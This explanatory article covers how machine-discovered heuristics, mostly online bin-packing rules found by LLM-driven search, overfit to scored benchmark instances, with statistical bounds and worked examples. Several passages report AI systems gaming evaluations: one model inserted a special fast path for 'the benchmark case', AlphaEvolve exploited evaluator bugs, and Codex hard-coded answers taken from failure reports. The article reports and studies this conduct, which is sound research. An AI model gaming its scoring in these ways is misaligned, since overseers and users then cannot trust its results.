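# Overfitting of machine-discovered heuristics to benchmark instances and fixed problem sizes

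## How heuristics are discovered by search, and what overfitting means here

Many practical problems, such as packing goods into containers, ordering jobs on machines, or assigning programs to servers, have far more possible solutions than any computer could check. Software that must solve them quickly relies on heuristics, which are fast rules that give good but not provably best solutions. For decades people wrote these rules by hand, or had a computer assemble them from parts that people had written. Since 2023 a newer method has spread, in which a large language model (LLM) writes and rewrites the code of a rule. A second program scores every version on a chosen set of example problems, and the LLM works from the best-scoring versions in the next round. The same method finds mathematical constructions, which are objects with required properties, built for a given size or dimension.

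Overfitting here means that the winning program gets part of its score from peculiarities of the examples and does worse on other problems. This matters in practice because some of these programs already run in production. Google DeepMind (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported that a scheduling heuristic found this way had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that the company had put such algorithms into critical parts of its infrastructure. But when Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, independently tested five LLM-generated packing rules on 6,064 problems from the wider literature, they found that most of the rules did not generalize well.

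### The search loop

An instance is one concrete problem to solve, such as one list of items to pack. The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate heuristic on chosen instances and returns its score. The scored instances are those whose results guide the search. The best-known form of this search loop is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They built it around a language model that they left unchanged throughout.

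The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which is usually a skeleton in which only one short function can change. In each round, the system takes two programs from its store and puts them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the header of a third program for the language model to complete. The evaluator then runs the new program on every scored instance and combines the results into a single number, for instance their mean. The system discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or return an invalid output. It adds the others to the store, where high scores and short code raise a program's chance of appearing in a later prompt.

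The store is split into several separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the populations and restarts each emptied one from the best program of a surviving population. Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled on the order of a million programs from the model for their results. At the end, the user takes the program with the highest score.

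Three systems recur in this literature. FunSearch (2023) evolved a single Python function of some 10 to 20 lines. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that stores a plain-language statement of the idea next to each program. That system was developed independently of FunSearch and found its packing rule after about 2,000 model queries. AlphaEvolve (2025), the direct successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples, according to the comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

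Later search loops often give the model much more information about the scored instances than FunSearch does, which bears directly on overfitting. In FunSearch, those instances influence the model only through the choice of programs in the prompt. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied a loop in which three commercial models speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. After each attempt, the models received the speed and the correctness verdict for every scored configuration. Although nobody had asked it to aim at the benchmark, one model added a special fast path and described the case it covered as "the benchmark case".

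### Online bin packing

The standard test problem in this literature is online bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately and stay there. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. Two classic rules serve as baselines. First Fit puts each item in the earliest opened bin that has room for it, and Best Fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room.

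*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes First Fit and Best Fit as cases of one scheme. A priority function scores every bin with enough room, always including an empty one, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. In Best Fit, the score is the item's size minus the bin's remaining space, so a tight fit scores near zero and a loose one far below zero. In First Fit, bins later in the queue score lower. FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics both search for a better priority function, and FunSearch starts from Best Fit.

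Suppose items of size 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2 arrive in that order and must be packed into bins of capacity 10. The 5 opens bin 1, and the 6, which doesn't fit there, opens bin 2. When the 3 arrives, bin 1 has 5 units of space left and bin 2 has 4. Best Fit scores bin 1 at 3 − 5 = −2, bin 2 at 3 − 4 = −1 and an empty bin at 3 − 10 = −7, so it puts the item in bin 2, which has the highest score. First Fit would put it in bin 1.

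| Item | First Fit puts it in | Space left in the open bins | Best Fit puts it in | Space left in the open bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1 | 5 | bin 1 | 5 |
| 6 | bin 2 | 5, 4 | bin 2 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | bin 1 | 2, 4 | bin 2 | 5, 1 |
| 4 | bin 2 | 2, 0 | bin 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | bin 1 | 0, 0 | bin 3 | 1, 1, 8 |

First Fit needs two bins and Best Fit needs three. If the list is instead 5, 7, 3, 5, the 3 fits with either the first 5 or the 7. Best Fit puts it with the 7, which fills that bin exactly, and the last 5 fills the other bin, so it needs only two. First Fit puts the 3 with the first 5, so the last 5 needs a third bin.

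The usual measure of a packing rule is average excess bins, the percentage of bins used above a lower bound, averaged over instances. Sim and colleagues set the bound at the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. The items in each of the two lists add up to 20, so the bound is two bins. First Fit has 0% excess on the first list and 50% on the second, and Best Fit has the reverse, so both average 25%. A search that evaluated rules only on the first list would rank First Fit well ahead, and one that used only the second would rank Best Fit well ahead, even though both calculated the excess correctly.

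### The generalization gap

Write s(h, x) for the score of program h on instance x, with higher meaning better. For packing, s can be minus the percentage of excess bins. The search uses m scored instances x₁, …, xₘ from some source D, such as a random generator with fixed settings, and the evaluator computes their mean score:

A(h) = [s(h, x₁) + … + s(h, xₘ)] / m

The instances that the user cares about follow a target distribution T, which may or may not be the same as D. What matters to the user is the expected score there:

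E_T(h) = the expected value of s(h, x) for a random instance x from T

The generalization gap is A(h) − E_T(h). *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, 2019) compares the same two quantities for algorithms with tunable parameters. The theory for those algorithms predates the language-model systems.

Suppose that the target consists of the two lists above, equally likely, and that the evaluator uses only the first. First Fit then has A = 0 and E_T = −25, a gap of 25 percentage points. Best Fit has A = −50 and the same E_T, so it is equally good on the target, but its gap is −25. The search keeps First Fit because its A is higher, so the selected rule has a positive gap. This bias comes from choosing a winner by its score, and it grows with the number of candidates.

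A small gap does not show that a rule is good. A rule that packs badly everywhere has a gap near zero, because it scores about as badly on the scored instances as it does elsewhere; *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) makes the same point about learned predictors. A large gap does not prove overfitting either, since one set of instances may be harder than another. On the OR-Library benchmarks, a public collection of packing problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured Best Fit at 5.81% excess on the set with the shortest lists and 4.94% on the set with the longest, though nobody had fitted it to either set. It is therefore sounder to compare how far h beats a fixed baseline on the scored instances with how far it beats the same baseline on the target.

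Even margins can be misleading. In Gallego's audit, one kernel ran 1.40 times as fast as its starting program on the scored sizes but only 1.01 times as fast on a larger one. The graphics processor's memory was already the bottleneck for both programs at the larger size, so no improvement could show.

The gap also depends on what the user wants from the program, and this differs between heuristics and mathematical constructions. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, the goal is the best object at one fixed size, such as a packing of 11 shapes. The target is then the scored instance itself, so the gap is zero by definition, however specialized the code is. In generalizer mode, the program must produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its results over a range of n. Treating a search-mode result as a general method changes the target T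 after the search has ended.

### New instances, new distributions, new sizes

With the source D in between, the gap splits into two parts:

A(h) − E_T(h) = [A(h) − E_D(h)] + [E_D(h) − E_T(h)]

The first bracket is failure on new instances from the same source, and it can be large. Balcan's *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) explains that if the family of candidate algorithms is rich enough, some member captures accidents of the training instances, and in the extreme case it stores their solutions. Her running example fills a knapsack by taking items in decreasing order of value divided by size to the power ρ. It can capture few such accidents because ρ is its only tunable parameter, whereas a free-form program of a hundred lines can capture many more. Using more instances from D in the search shrinks this bracket. It can be measured on held-out instances from D whose results play no part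 in the search or in the choice of the winner.

The second bracket is the loss under distribution shift, which occurs when later instances come from a different source than the scored ones. Scoring more instances from D does not reduce it. One of Gallego's tasks sorts numbers into buckets, with the scored inputs spread evenly over the buckets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a winning program that ran 6.87 times as fast as the starting program on such inputs, but 1.02 times as fast on inputs that crowd into a few buckets. The program's whole strategy depended on an even spread, although its code contained no test to detect the benchmark.

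A change in problem size is formally another shift, in which T is the same generator with a different n. It deserves separate treatment because a user may know the distribution of item sizes well without knowing how many items will arrive, and because size alone can affect how well a rule works. Liu and colleagues tested a packing rule from a code-only variant of their system. On lists of 5,000 items, the length used for scoring, it used 3.23% more bins than the lower bound. On lists of 1,000 items from the same distribution, with bins of the same capacity, it used 148.63% more. A rule may also keep its solution quality at a larger size while its running time grows sharply, which an evaluator that counts only bins will not detect.

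### Worst-case loss

All the quantities so far are averages, and an average can hide a disaster on a rare input. The fourth measure is the largest loss against a baseline b over every valid instance:

W(h) = the maximum of s(b, x) − s(h, x) over all valid x

It does not refer to any distribution. Similarly, guarantees in classical algorithm theory must hold on the worst-case input, though Balcan notes that such inputs may be rare or absent in practice. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machine-evolved system software. It takes the original human-written program as b and looks for a valid workload on which the evolved version crashes, returns an invalid result, gives a worse solution, or exceeds the original's running time or memory use by a set factor.

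Their condition for worse quality is easy to meet because it requires only one such workload. First Fit and Best Fit each meet it against the other, on lists of four and five items, although no search fitted either of them to anything. A single losing instance therefore shows that h does not dominate b. Whether h is overfitted depends on how common such instances are under T and how much worse h performs on them, and a search for bad inputs does not measure how common they are.

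### Wrong answers and faulty scoring

Two other faults lower the value of a discovered program, and reports of failure often run them together with overfitting.

An overfitted bin-packing heuristic still packs every item legally but uses too many bins. This differs from a program that gives wrong answers, such as an overfull bin, a schedule that runs two jobs on one machine at once, or a number that is off in the last digit. A validity check at run time catches the overfull bin but not the wasted ones. A program can have both faults if it is correct on the scored inputs and wrong on others. Gallego counted 53 cases in which a kernel beat its starting program on the scored configurations. Sixteen of those gains did not carry over to a held-out configuration, and in two of the sixteen the kernel returned wrong results there. One of the two had been 36.5 times as fast as the starting program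 on the scored configurations, but it contained a wrong constant in code that only other configurations would reach. Another twelve kernels were correct but fitted to the scored configurations, nine by treating those configurations as special cases and three through a strategy that suited them. The last two had no room left to improve.

A program can also exploit a bug in the scoring code, in which case its score is wrong even on the scored instances. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that replaced a global condition with a finite set of checks. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, a candidate can be negative between those points and get a score that no valid function could reach. Running a stricter evaluator on the same instance detects this kind of exploit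 but doesn't change the score of an overfitted program.

This is why a trustworthy evaluator protects against overfitting less than it seems to. In bin packing, the evaluator scores a rule by counting the bins it uses, which leaves little room for error. According to Herrmann and Pallez, the evaluator behind c12, FunSearch's best-known rule for uniformly distributed item sizes, counted bins on 20 lists of 120 items. For c14, the counterpart for sizes from a Weibull distribution (a bell-like curve common in models of real workloads), it used five lists of 5,000 items. Those counts can all be correct and still give no information about how the rules perform on lists with other item sizes, another bin capacity or another length.

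## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

A packing rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same list, but its score still contains sampling error because the scored lists are only a sample from their source D, and some samples suit a rule better than D does on average. If a rule's score has standard deviation σ across instances, its mean score A(h) over m independent instances differs from its expected score E_D(h) by a random error with standard deviation σ/√m. This error averages out to zero for a rule chosen before seeing any scores, but it tends to be favourable for the top scorer among many, because a favourable error helps a rule reach the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

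### The size of the effect

Suppose that N candidates all have the same expected score and that their errors e₁, …, e_N are normally distributed. The search then simply picks the candidate with the largest error. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t · max eᵢ)] ≤ E[exp(t · e₁)] + … + E[exp(t · e_N)] = N · exp(t²σ²/(2m))

The first step is Jensen's inequality for convex functions, and the second holds because the largest of N positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/(2m). The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2m ln N)/σ, which leaves

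E[max eᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln N) / √m

If σ is 1 percentage point of excess bins and N is one million, roughly the number of programs that FunSearch sampled, the limit is 2.35 points with five scored instances and 0.17 points with 1,000. If the errors are independent, the exact expectation is slightly lower, at 4.86 standard deviations instead of 5.26, so the winner's score is on average about 2.2 points too good with five instances and 0.15 with 1,000. A two-point lead on five instances could therefore be pure luck. Reducing the number of candidates to 2,000, as in Evolution of Heuristics, only lowers the limit for five instances to 1.74 points, whereas using four times as many instances halves the inflation.

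These figures are rough upper limits. They also apply to closely related programs, because the derivation doesn't assume that the candidates' errors are independent, but the real inflation there is smaller. Programs with common ancestors pack most lists alike, and an error they all share cannot change their ranking. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 the 2.2 points become 0.7. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found the same effect in image classifiers, whose similarity lets a test set stay useful for longer.

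Differences in merit between candidates reduce the inflation further. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as (1 − r) · w · κ, where w is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, κ is the expected maximum in standard deviations (4.86 for a million candidates), and r is the share of the variance that comes from true differences. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and σ is again 1, r is 0.83 with five instances. The winner's measured score is then about 0.9 points too high, but its true score is about 4.4 points above the average candidate's. Late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally good, r falls towards zero and the ranking is mostly due to luck.

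A loop that edits one program at a time and keeps every apparent improvement has the same problem. Suppose an edit makes the program worse by e and the measurement error has standard deviation e. The loop accepts the edit about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* puts the mean measurement error of these accepted edits at 1.53e, so a real loss of e looks like an average gain of about 0.5e.

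### Over-tuning in algorithm configuration

Researchers saw this effect before language models wrote heuristics. In algorithm configuration, a program tunes a solver's parameters on a set of training instances. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) calls it over-tuning when settings do well on the training instances but not on new ones. It also describes a rare worst case in which performance fell even on the training set, because the tuning program had replaced its best setting after testing on only some of the instances, which were not representative of the rest.

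The candidate with the best training score can still be a good choice, even if that score is inflated. In *ParamILS*, Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014) tuned CPLEX, a commercial optimization solver, ten times on one class of problems. On test instances, the default setting had a penalized average running time of 712 CPU seconds. The ten tuned settings averaged 327 seconds, with a very wide spread, and the one that performed best in training had an average of 23.4 seconds.

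In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs for machine-learning models. They found that overtuning was common and usually mild, but in some cases it was severe enough that the chosen settings generalized worse than the defaults.

### A guarantee for all candidates at once

The selection formula gives an average. A user may prefer a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score is off by more than a stated amount. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, start from the standard result for scores between 0 and 1. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above ε to 2 exp(−2ε²m). The union bound adds up the N failure probabilities, which gives 2N exp(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to δ and solving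 for ε gives

gap ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) )

For N = one million and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5. A gap of at most 0.01 then requires 17.5/(2 × 0.0001), or about 87,500 instances.

A packing score fits this scale if the evaluator divides the lower bound by the number of bins used. The guarantee for the 20 lists behind c12 is a gap of at most 0.66. For the five lists behind c14 it is 1.32, which exceeds the whole scale and so guarantees nothing.

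With σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation a score between 0 and 1 can have, the selection formula becomes √(ln N/(2m)), which is the Hoeffding bound without its confidence term. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover that extreme case, but a packing rule's scores on similar lists vary far less, so its actual gap is probably much closer to the selection formula's result with a realistic σ. The larger Hoeffding figure is still useful as a guarantee when nothing is known about how the scores vary.

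### When the search learns from its own scores

The union bound also requires that the N candidates do not depend on the scored instances. An evolutionary search violates this from its second round, because the scores determine which programs go into the next prompt. Suppose one rule happens to suit the first scored instance and another happens to suit the second. If a prompt contains both, the model may join them with an if-statement, and the new program then benefits from luck on both instances. Because that program depends on the scores, the number of programs tried no longer measures how much luck could have raised the best score.

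Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Its formal theory began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same group, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, illustrated the danger with a much older simulation by Freedman. He selected the variables that looked significant in pure noise, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and found apparent relationships that did not exist. Blum and Hardt observe that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with √k, where k is the number of submissions, whereas for candidates fixed in advance it grows only with √(ln k). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 and √(ln k) by 1.4.

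One repair is to count every program that the search could have written. There are at most 2^b programs of b bits, and that collection exists before anyone draws an instance. So the bound holds for whichever of them the search ends up with, once b ln 2 replaces ln N:

gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

A function of 500 characters at 8 bits each has 4,000 bits, and a gap of 0.01 then requires about 13.9 million instances instead of 87,500. Each further bit adds about 3,500 instances.

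*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a related bound that shrinks as 1/m instead of 1/√m. This bound requires a short program that labels every example correctly, which exists for recognizing prime numbers but not for packing. The paper's procedure also avoids the adaptive problem. It gives the model one set of examples and picks the winner on a separate validation set, whose scores never reach the model. The candidates are therefore independent of the validation set, and the smaller bound with ln N applies. The procedure often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples.

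Another way to allow feedback, which takes fewer resources, is to limit how much the search learns about the instances. The Ladder leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it reports. Few submissions can clear the margin, so few feedback histories are possible, and the history determines everything a competitor does next. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the reported best score is then of the order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n examples.

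Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce an AI agent's feedback to one bit, which tells it whether its latest model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the feedback leading to the seventh improvement can take about 14 million forms. That number replaces N, and with 5,000 validation examples the last model's accuracy is guaranteed to within 4.7 percentage points. The same count applies to packing, where a search that tried a million rules under one-bit feedback and stopped at its 20th improvement would need about 1.1 million lists for a gap of 0.01. FunSearch would need more lists, because its prompts draw on many scored programs and so pass on more information than one-bit feedback does.

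The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues follows the same principle through a different mechanism, Thresholdout. An analyst who asks whether a result holds up gets only a confirmation if the training and holdout averages are close, and a value blurred by random noise if they are not. With a holdout set of size n, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the analyst overfits at most about n² times. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) generalizes these results by showing that the amount of information a selection uses about the data limits the bias it causes. Choosing among N fixed candidates can use at most ln N of this information, which leads back to the selection formula.

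### What gives a program more room to fit

Numeric constants are the most obvious source of freedom. Sim and colleagues counted ten integer thresholds and ten decimal scores in c12, which is a list of if-statements. The search chose all 20 constants, and it scored c12 on the same number of lists. A threshold between 0 and 127 takes 7 bits, so the ten thresholds alone would add about 240,000 to the number of instances needed for a gap of 0.01. This is a worst-case calculation, and c12 does keep its advantage over Best Fit on new lists from the same source.

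Constants can also make a program specific to its setting. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves learning algorithms for simulated robots, describes a program for a two-legged walker with thresholds at fixed training steps. It improved performance on only two of eight other tasks. A program for a four-legged robot, with schedules defined as fractions of the training time, improved performance on six of eight. But each set of results comes from a single program, and a later version replaced the walker's program, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

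Nested conditions give a heuristic many more ways to fit the scored instances, since k yes-or-no tests can divide them into as many as 2^k groups and treat each group differently. At the extreme, the heuristic becomes a lookup table with one entry per instance. Detailed feedback makes such a table easy to write. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had two commercial coding agents write a program that recognizes Quran verses in faulty speech transcripts. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour, with failure reports that listed the correct verse numbers for every miss. OpenAI's Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code, on a scale where an empty program gets 2.0. But each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's programs contained none. One Codex program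 mapped a single garbled recording directly to its answer.

In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the answers from the reports, set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents about this, and isolated the runs from one another. The fixed verse numbers disappeared. Because they made all four changes at once, the study cannot show how much the feedback alone contributed.

Codex's average gap between scored and held-out recordings in that study was 0.231, and Claude's was 0.052. Most of the difference came from a single error on one of only two held-out recordings that contained no recitation. Codex had a lower held-out error than Claude in recognizing and splitting verses, 0.085 against 0.121. Its extra tuning to the scored recordings neither helped nor hurt it on new ones.

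### Short programs and familiar code

The same arithmetic explains why free-form programs often overfit less than the bounds allow. FunSearch's preference for short code reduces the number of bits needed to describe a program. That number also depends on the encoding. A language model assigns high probability to familiar patterns, so an encoding based on the model can be much shorter than the program text.

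Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents that develop machine-learning models. After one agent had searched with access to validation scores, a fresh agent received the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), but no validation feedback. It came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The experimenters then gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. None of those 38 advantages could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, although six of the 64 sound checkpoints also failed this test. A short summary can evidently convey a good strategy to another model, but not gains that depend on the accidents of a particular data set.

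A model's preference for familiar code gives only limited reassurance about heuristics, because it counts as prior knowledge only if it is independent of the instances used for scoring. Public benchmarks such as OR-Library may well be in the model's training data, along with code already tuned to them, and the model may prefer such code for that reason.

### Gaps measured in recent searches

Under ordinary conditions, with numerical scores but no access to the validation data, the agents of Bertran and colleagues showed no overfitting on any of eight tasks. Their results were as good or slightly better when one-bit feedback replaced the scores. But these searches had at least 5,000 validation examples, a thousand times the number of lists behind c14, so they provide little evidence about searches that score only a handful of instances.

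Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied how noisy evaluation affects an evolutionary search over programs for data-science competitions. Earlier work had found that choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. When the agents split the data and reported their own scores, the search reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 on the competition leaderboards after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the search used one fixed, hidden set to score programs and another to choose the final one, it reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

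Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to evaluation noise rather than memorized data, because choosing the final program on the hidden set that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the unused set. This is a selection effect in which a lucky split raised a program's score and the search kept the program. A gap can therefore arise without any special cases in the code, so inspecting the winning program would not reveal it.

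There is less evidence from packing itself. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports that its evolved rules kept their advantage over competing search methods on new sequences from the training distribution. That result is evidence that the rules are good, but it does not measure how much selection had raised their scores.

These formulas all cover only further instances from the same source D, not distribution shift. One of the settings in *ParamILS* shows the difference. Hutter and colleagues had tuned it with a limit of 300 CPU seconds per run, and it did well on unseen instances under that limit but lost its advantage when they raised the limit to 3,600. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of evolved heuristics on other distributions to scoring them on instances from a fixed source.

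## What evolved bin-packing rules do, and where they fail

Researchers have studied distribution shift most closely in online bin packing, where the evolved rules are short enough to work through by hand. Best Fit and First Fit open a new bin only when no open bin has room for the item. FunSearch's c12 and c14 and the Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) rule sometimes open a new bin even when an open one has room, which explains much of why they do better on the distributions they were evolved for and worse on others.

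### c12 and the space that no item can fill

FunSearch evolved c12 for items with uniformly distributed whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. c12 scores a bin based only on the space that would remain after the item is added.

| Leftover | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

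An empty bin is always available and, with these item sizes, has a leftover of at least 50, so it scores 0.99. A bin with a leftover between 8 and 21 scores less, so c12 never uses it. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the lines of code for this range could be deleted. In effect, c12 picks a very tight fit if there is one and otherwise the earliest bin with a leftover of 22 or more.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 55 and 70 units of space. Best Fit puts it in the bin with 55, which leaves 15. No item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units will stay empty. c12 scores that bin at 0.97 and the other at 0.99, so it puts the item in the bin with 70. The 30 units left there can still take an item of 20 to 30, and a later item of 48 to 55 would fill or nearly fill the other bin. If the bin with 55 were the only open one, c12 would open a new bin. This uses an extra bin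 immediately and helps only if well-fitting items arrive later.

Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used on average 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on 1,000 lists of 500 items from the training distribution. They also tested a simplified version that applies Best Fit to leftovers below 7 and First Fit to leftovers above 21. It used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and differed by one bin on the rest.

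### The same problem in other units

The thresholds in c12 are absolute numbers, so its choices depend on the unit of measurement. In a constructed example, not taken from any of the studies, every item size and the bin capacity are multiplied by ten, as in a switch from centimetres to millimetres. Items now range from 200 to 1,000 and bins hold 1,500. Any packing of the old list still works for the new one, with the same number of bins, and Best Fit and First Fit make the same choices as before.

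c12 does not. All leftovers are now multiples of ten. An exact fit still scores 4, a leftover of 10 scores 0.95, a leftover of 20 scores 0.98, and everything from 30 upwards scores 0.99. The rule still takes an exact fit and avoids leftovers of 10 and 20, but otherwise it uses the earliest bin with room, so it has almost turned into First Fit. The item of 40 is now 400, and the two open bins have 550 and 700 units of space. Both score 0.99, and the item goes into whichever bin is older. If that is the bin with 550, the remaining 150 units are wasted, just as under Best Fit.

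A user can prevent this by converting all sizes to a capacity of 150 before calling c12, but the rule still depends on the mix of sizes. Suppose every item measures between 65 and 71 in the original units. Any two of them fit in one bin and leave between 8 and 20 units, the range c12 avoids. It therefore puts every item in its own bin and uses twice as many bins as Best Fit, however long the list is. All of these sizes occur in c12's training distribution, but mixed with others that fit better.

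### c14 and the EoH rule

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins of capacity 100 and a Weibull distribution in which items average about 40. For an item of size s and a bin with b units of space, the rule first calculates

f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where c is the largest space in any bin, normally the capacity of an empty one. It then makes the score negative for every bin that is not an exact fit. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

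Because of this last step, the order of the bins affects the choice. For example, suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 45 and 61 units of space, in that order, followed by empty bins. The value of f is 76.9 for the bin with 45, 40.4 for the bin with 61 and 6.4 for an empty bin. The final scores are −76.9 for the bin with 45, 36.5 for the bin with 61 and 34.0 for the first empty bin, so c14 puts the item in the bin with 61. If the two open bins swap places, the first empty bin scores 70.5 and both open bins score below zero, so c14 opens a new bin.

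Herrmann and Pallez could not work out how c14 behaves from its code, so they compared its choices item by item with those of Worst Fit, which puts each item in the emptiest open bin. In their approximate description, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin if the space left there would exceed about 20, and opens a new bin if not. The threshold of 20 does not appear in the code.

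Changing the units also affects c14. If all sizes are ten times as large, the first term of f grows tenfold, the second stays the same and the third shrinks to a tenth. In the example where the bins have 45 and 61 units of space, in that order, the bin with 61 (now 610) scores 374.9 and the first empty bin scores 376.3, so c14 opens a new bin instead of using an open one, as it did before.

The loss can be far greater when the items are small compared with the bins. If every item has size 100 and the capacity is 1,000, a new bin next to the last used one scores 80.8, while every used bin scores zero or less, so c14 gives each item its own bin and uses ten times as many bins as necessary.

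The EoH rule, from Liu and colleagues, is less sensitive to units. With d for the leftover, its score can be written as

b / [(eᵈ + 0.7)eᵈ] + s√d/(s + d) + 0.3

with a further 0.5 if d is more than three times the item's size. The first term matters only when the fit is almost exact. The second is largest when d equals s, which means that the bin would have room for another item of the same size. For an item of 40 and a capacity of 100, the rule prefers a leftover of 0 or 1. It then prefers open bins with a leftover of at least 27, and after those an empty bin. Like c12, it leaves a range of possible placements unused.

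If all sizes grow tenfold, the second term grows by a factor of √10 for every bin, which does not change the order of the bins. Liu and colleagues tested both rules on lists of 1,000 items with capacities from 100 to 500. Best Fit's excess hardly changed, from 4.87% at the smallest capacity to 4.50% at the largest, which suggests that item sizes grew with capacity. The EoH rule's excess also stayed level, at 2.24% and 2.13%. c14's excess rose from 3.78% to 6.75%, so it beat Best Fit at the smallest capacity but did worse at the largest.

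### Many items, few small ones

According to Herrmann and Pallez, all these rules achieve their gains only when the list is long and few items are smaller than the gap that the rule avoids. If small items are common, they can fill the gaps that Best Fit leaves, so there is less reason to open bins early. In the Weibull distribution behind c14, only about 8% of items are smaller than 20.

The FunSearch paper's results show why length matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured c14 at 0.68% excess on lists of 5,000 items, 0.32% on 10,000 and 0.03% on 100,000. A list of 5,000 items needs about 2,000 bins, so these percentages correspond to about 14, 13 and 12 extra bins. Best Fit's excess was 3.98% on the shortest lists and 3.79% on the longest, or about 80 and 1,500 extra bins. c14 apparently holds a roughly constant number of bins open for items that fit well, however long the list is.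 These bins are a tiny share of the total on a long list, but on a short one they can outnumber the bins the rule has saved. At capacity 500, the same conversion gives 27 to 30 extra bins at all three tested lengths, about twice as many as at capacity 100.

c12 needs fewer items to pay off. On lists from its own distribution, Herrmann and Pallez found that it did worse on average than Best Fit below about 90 items. Its scored lists had 120, so a user with the right item sizes but somewhat shorter lists would already lose by using it.

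The example with items between 65 and 71 shows that the two conditions are not enough. Its list can be any length and contains no small items, yet c12 packs it very badly. The sizes must also vary enough that a well-fitting item eventually arrives.

### Two thresholds instead of twenty constants

Herrmann and Pallez reduced the common strategy to a rule with two thresholds, a and b. The rule puts an item in the best-fitting bin if the space left there would be at most a. Otherwise, it uses First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit to choose among the bins where the space left would be at least b. If there are none, it opens a new bin.

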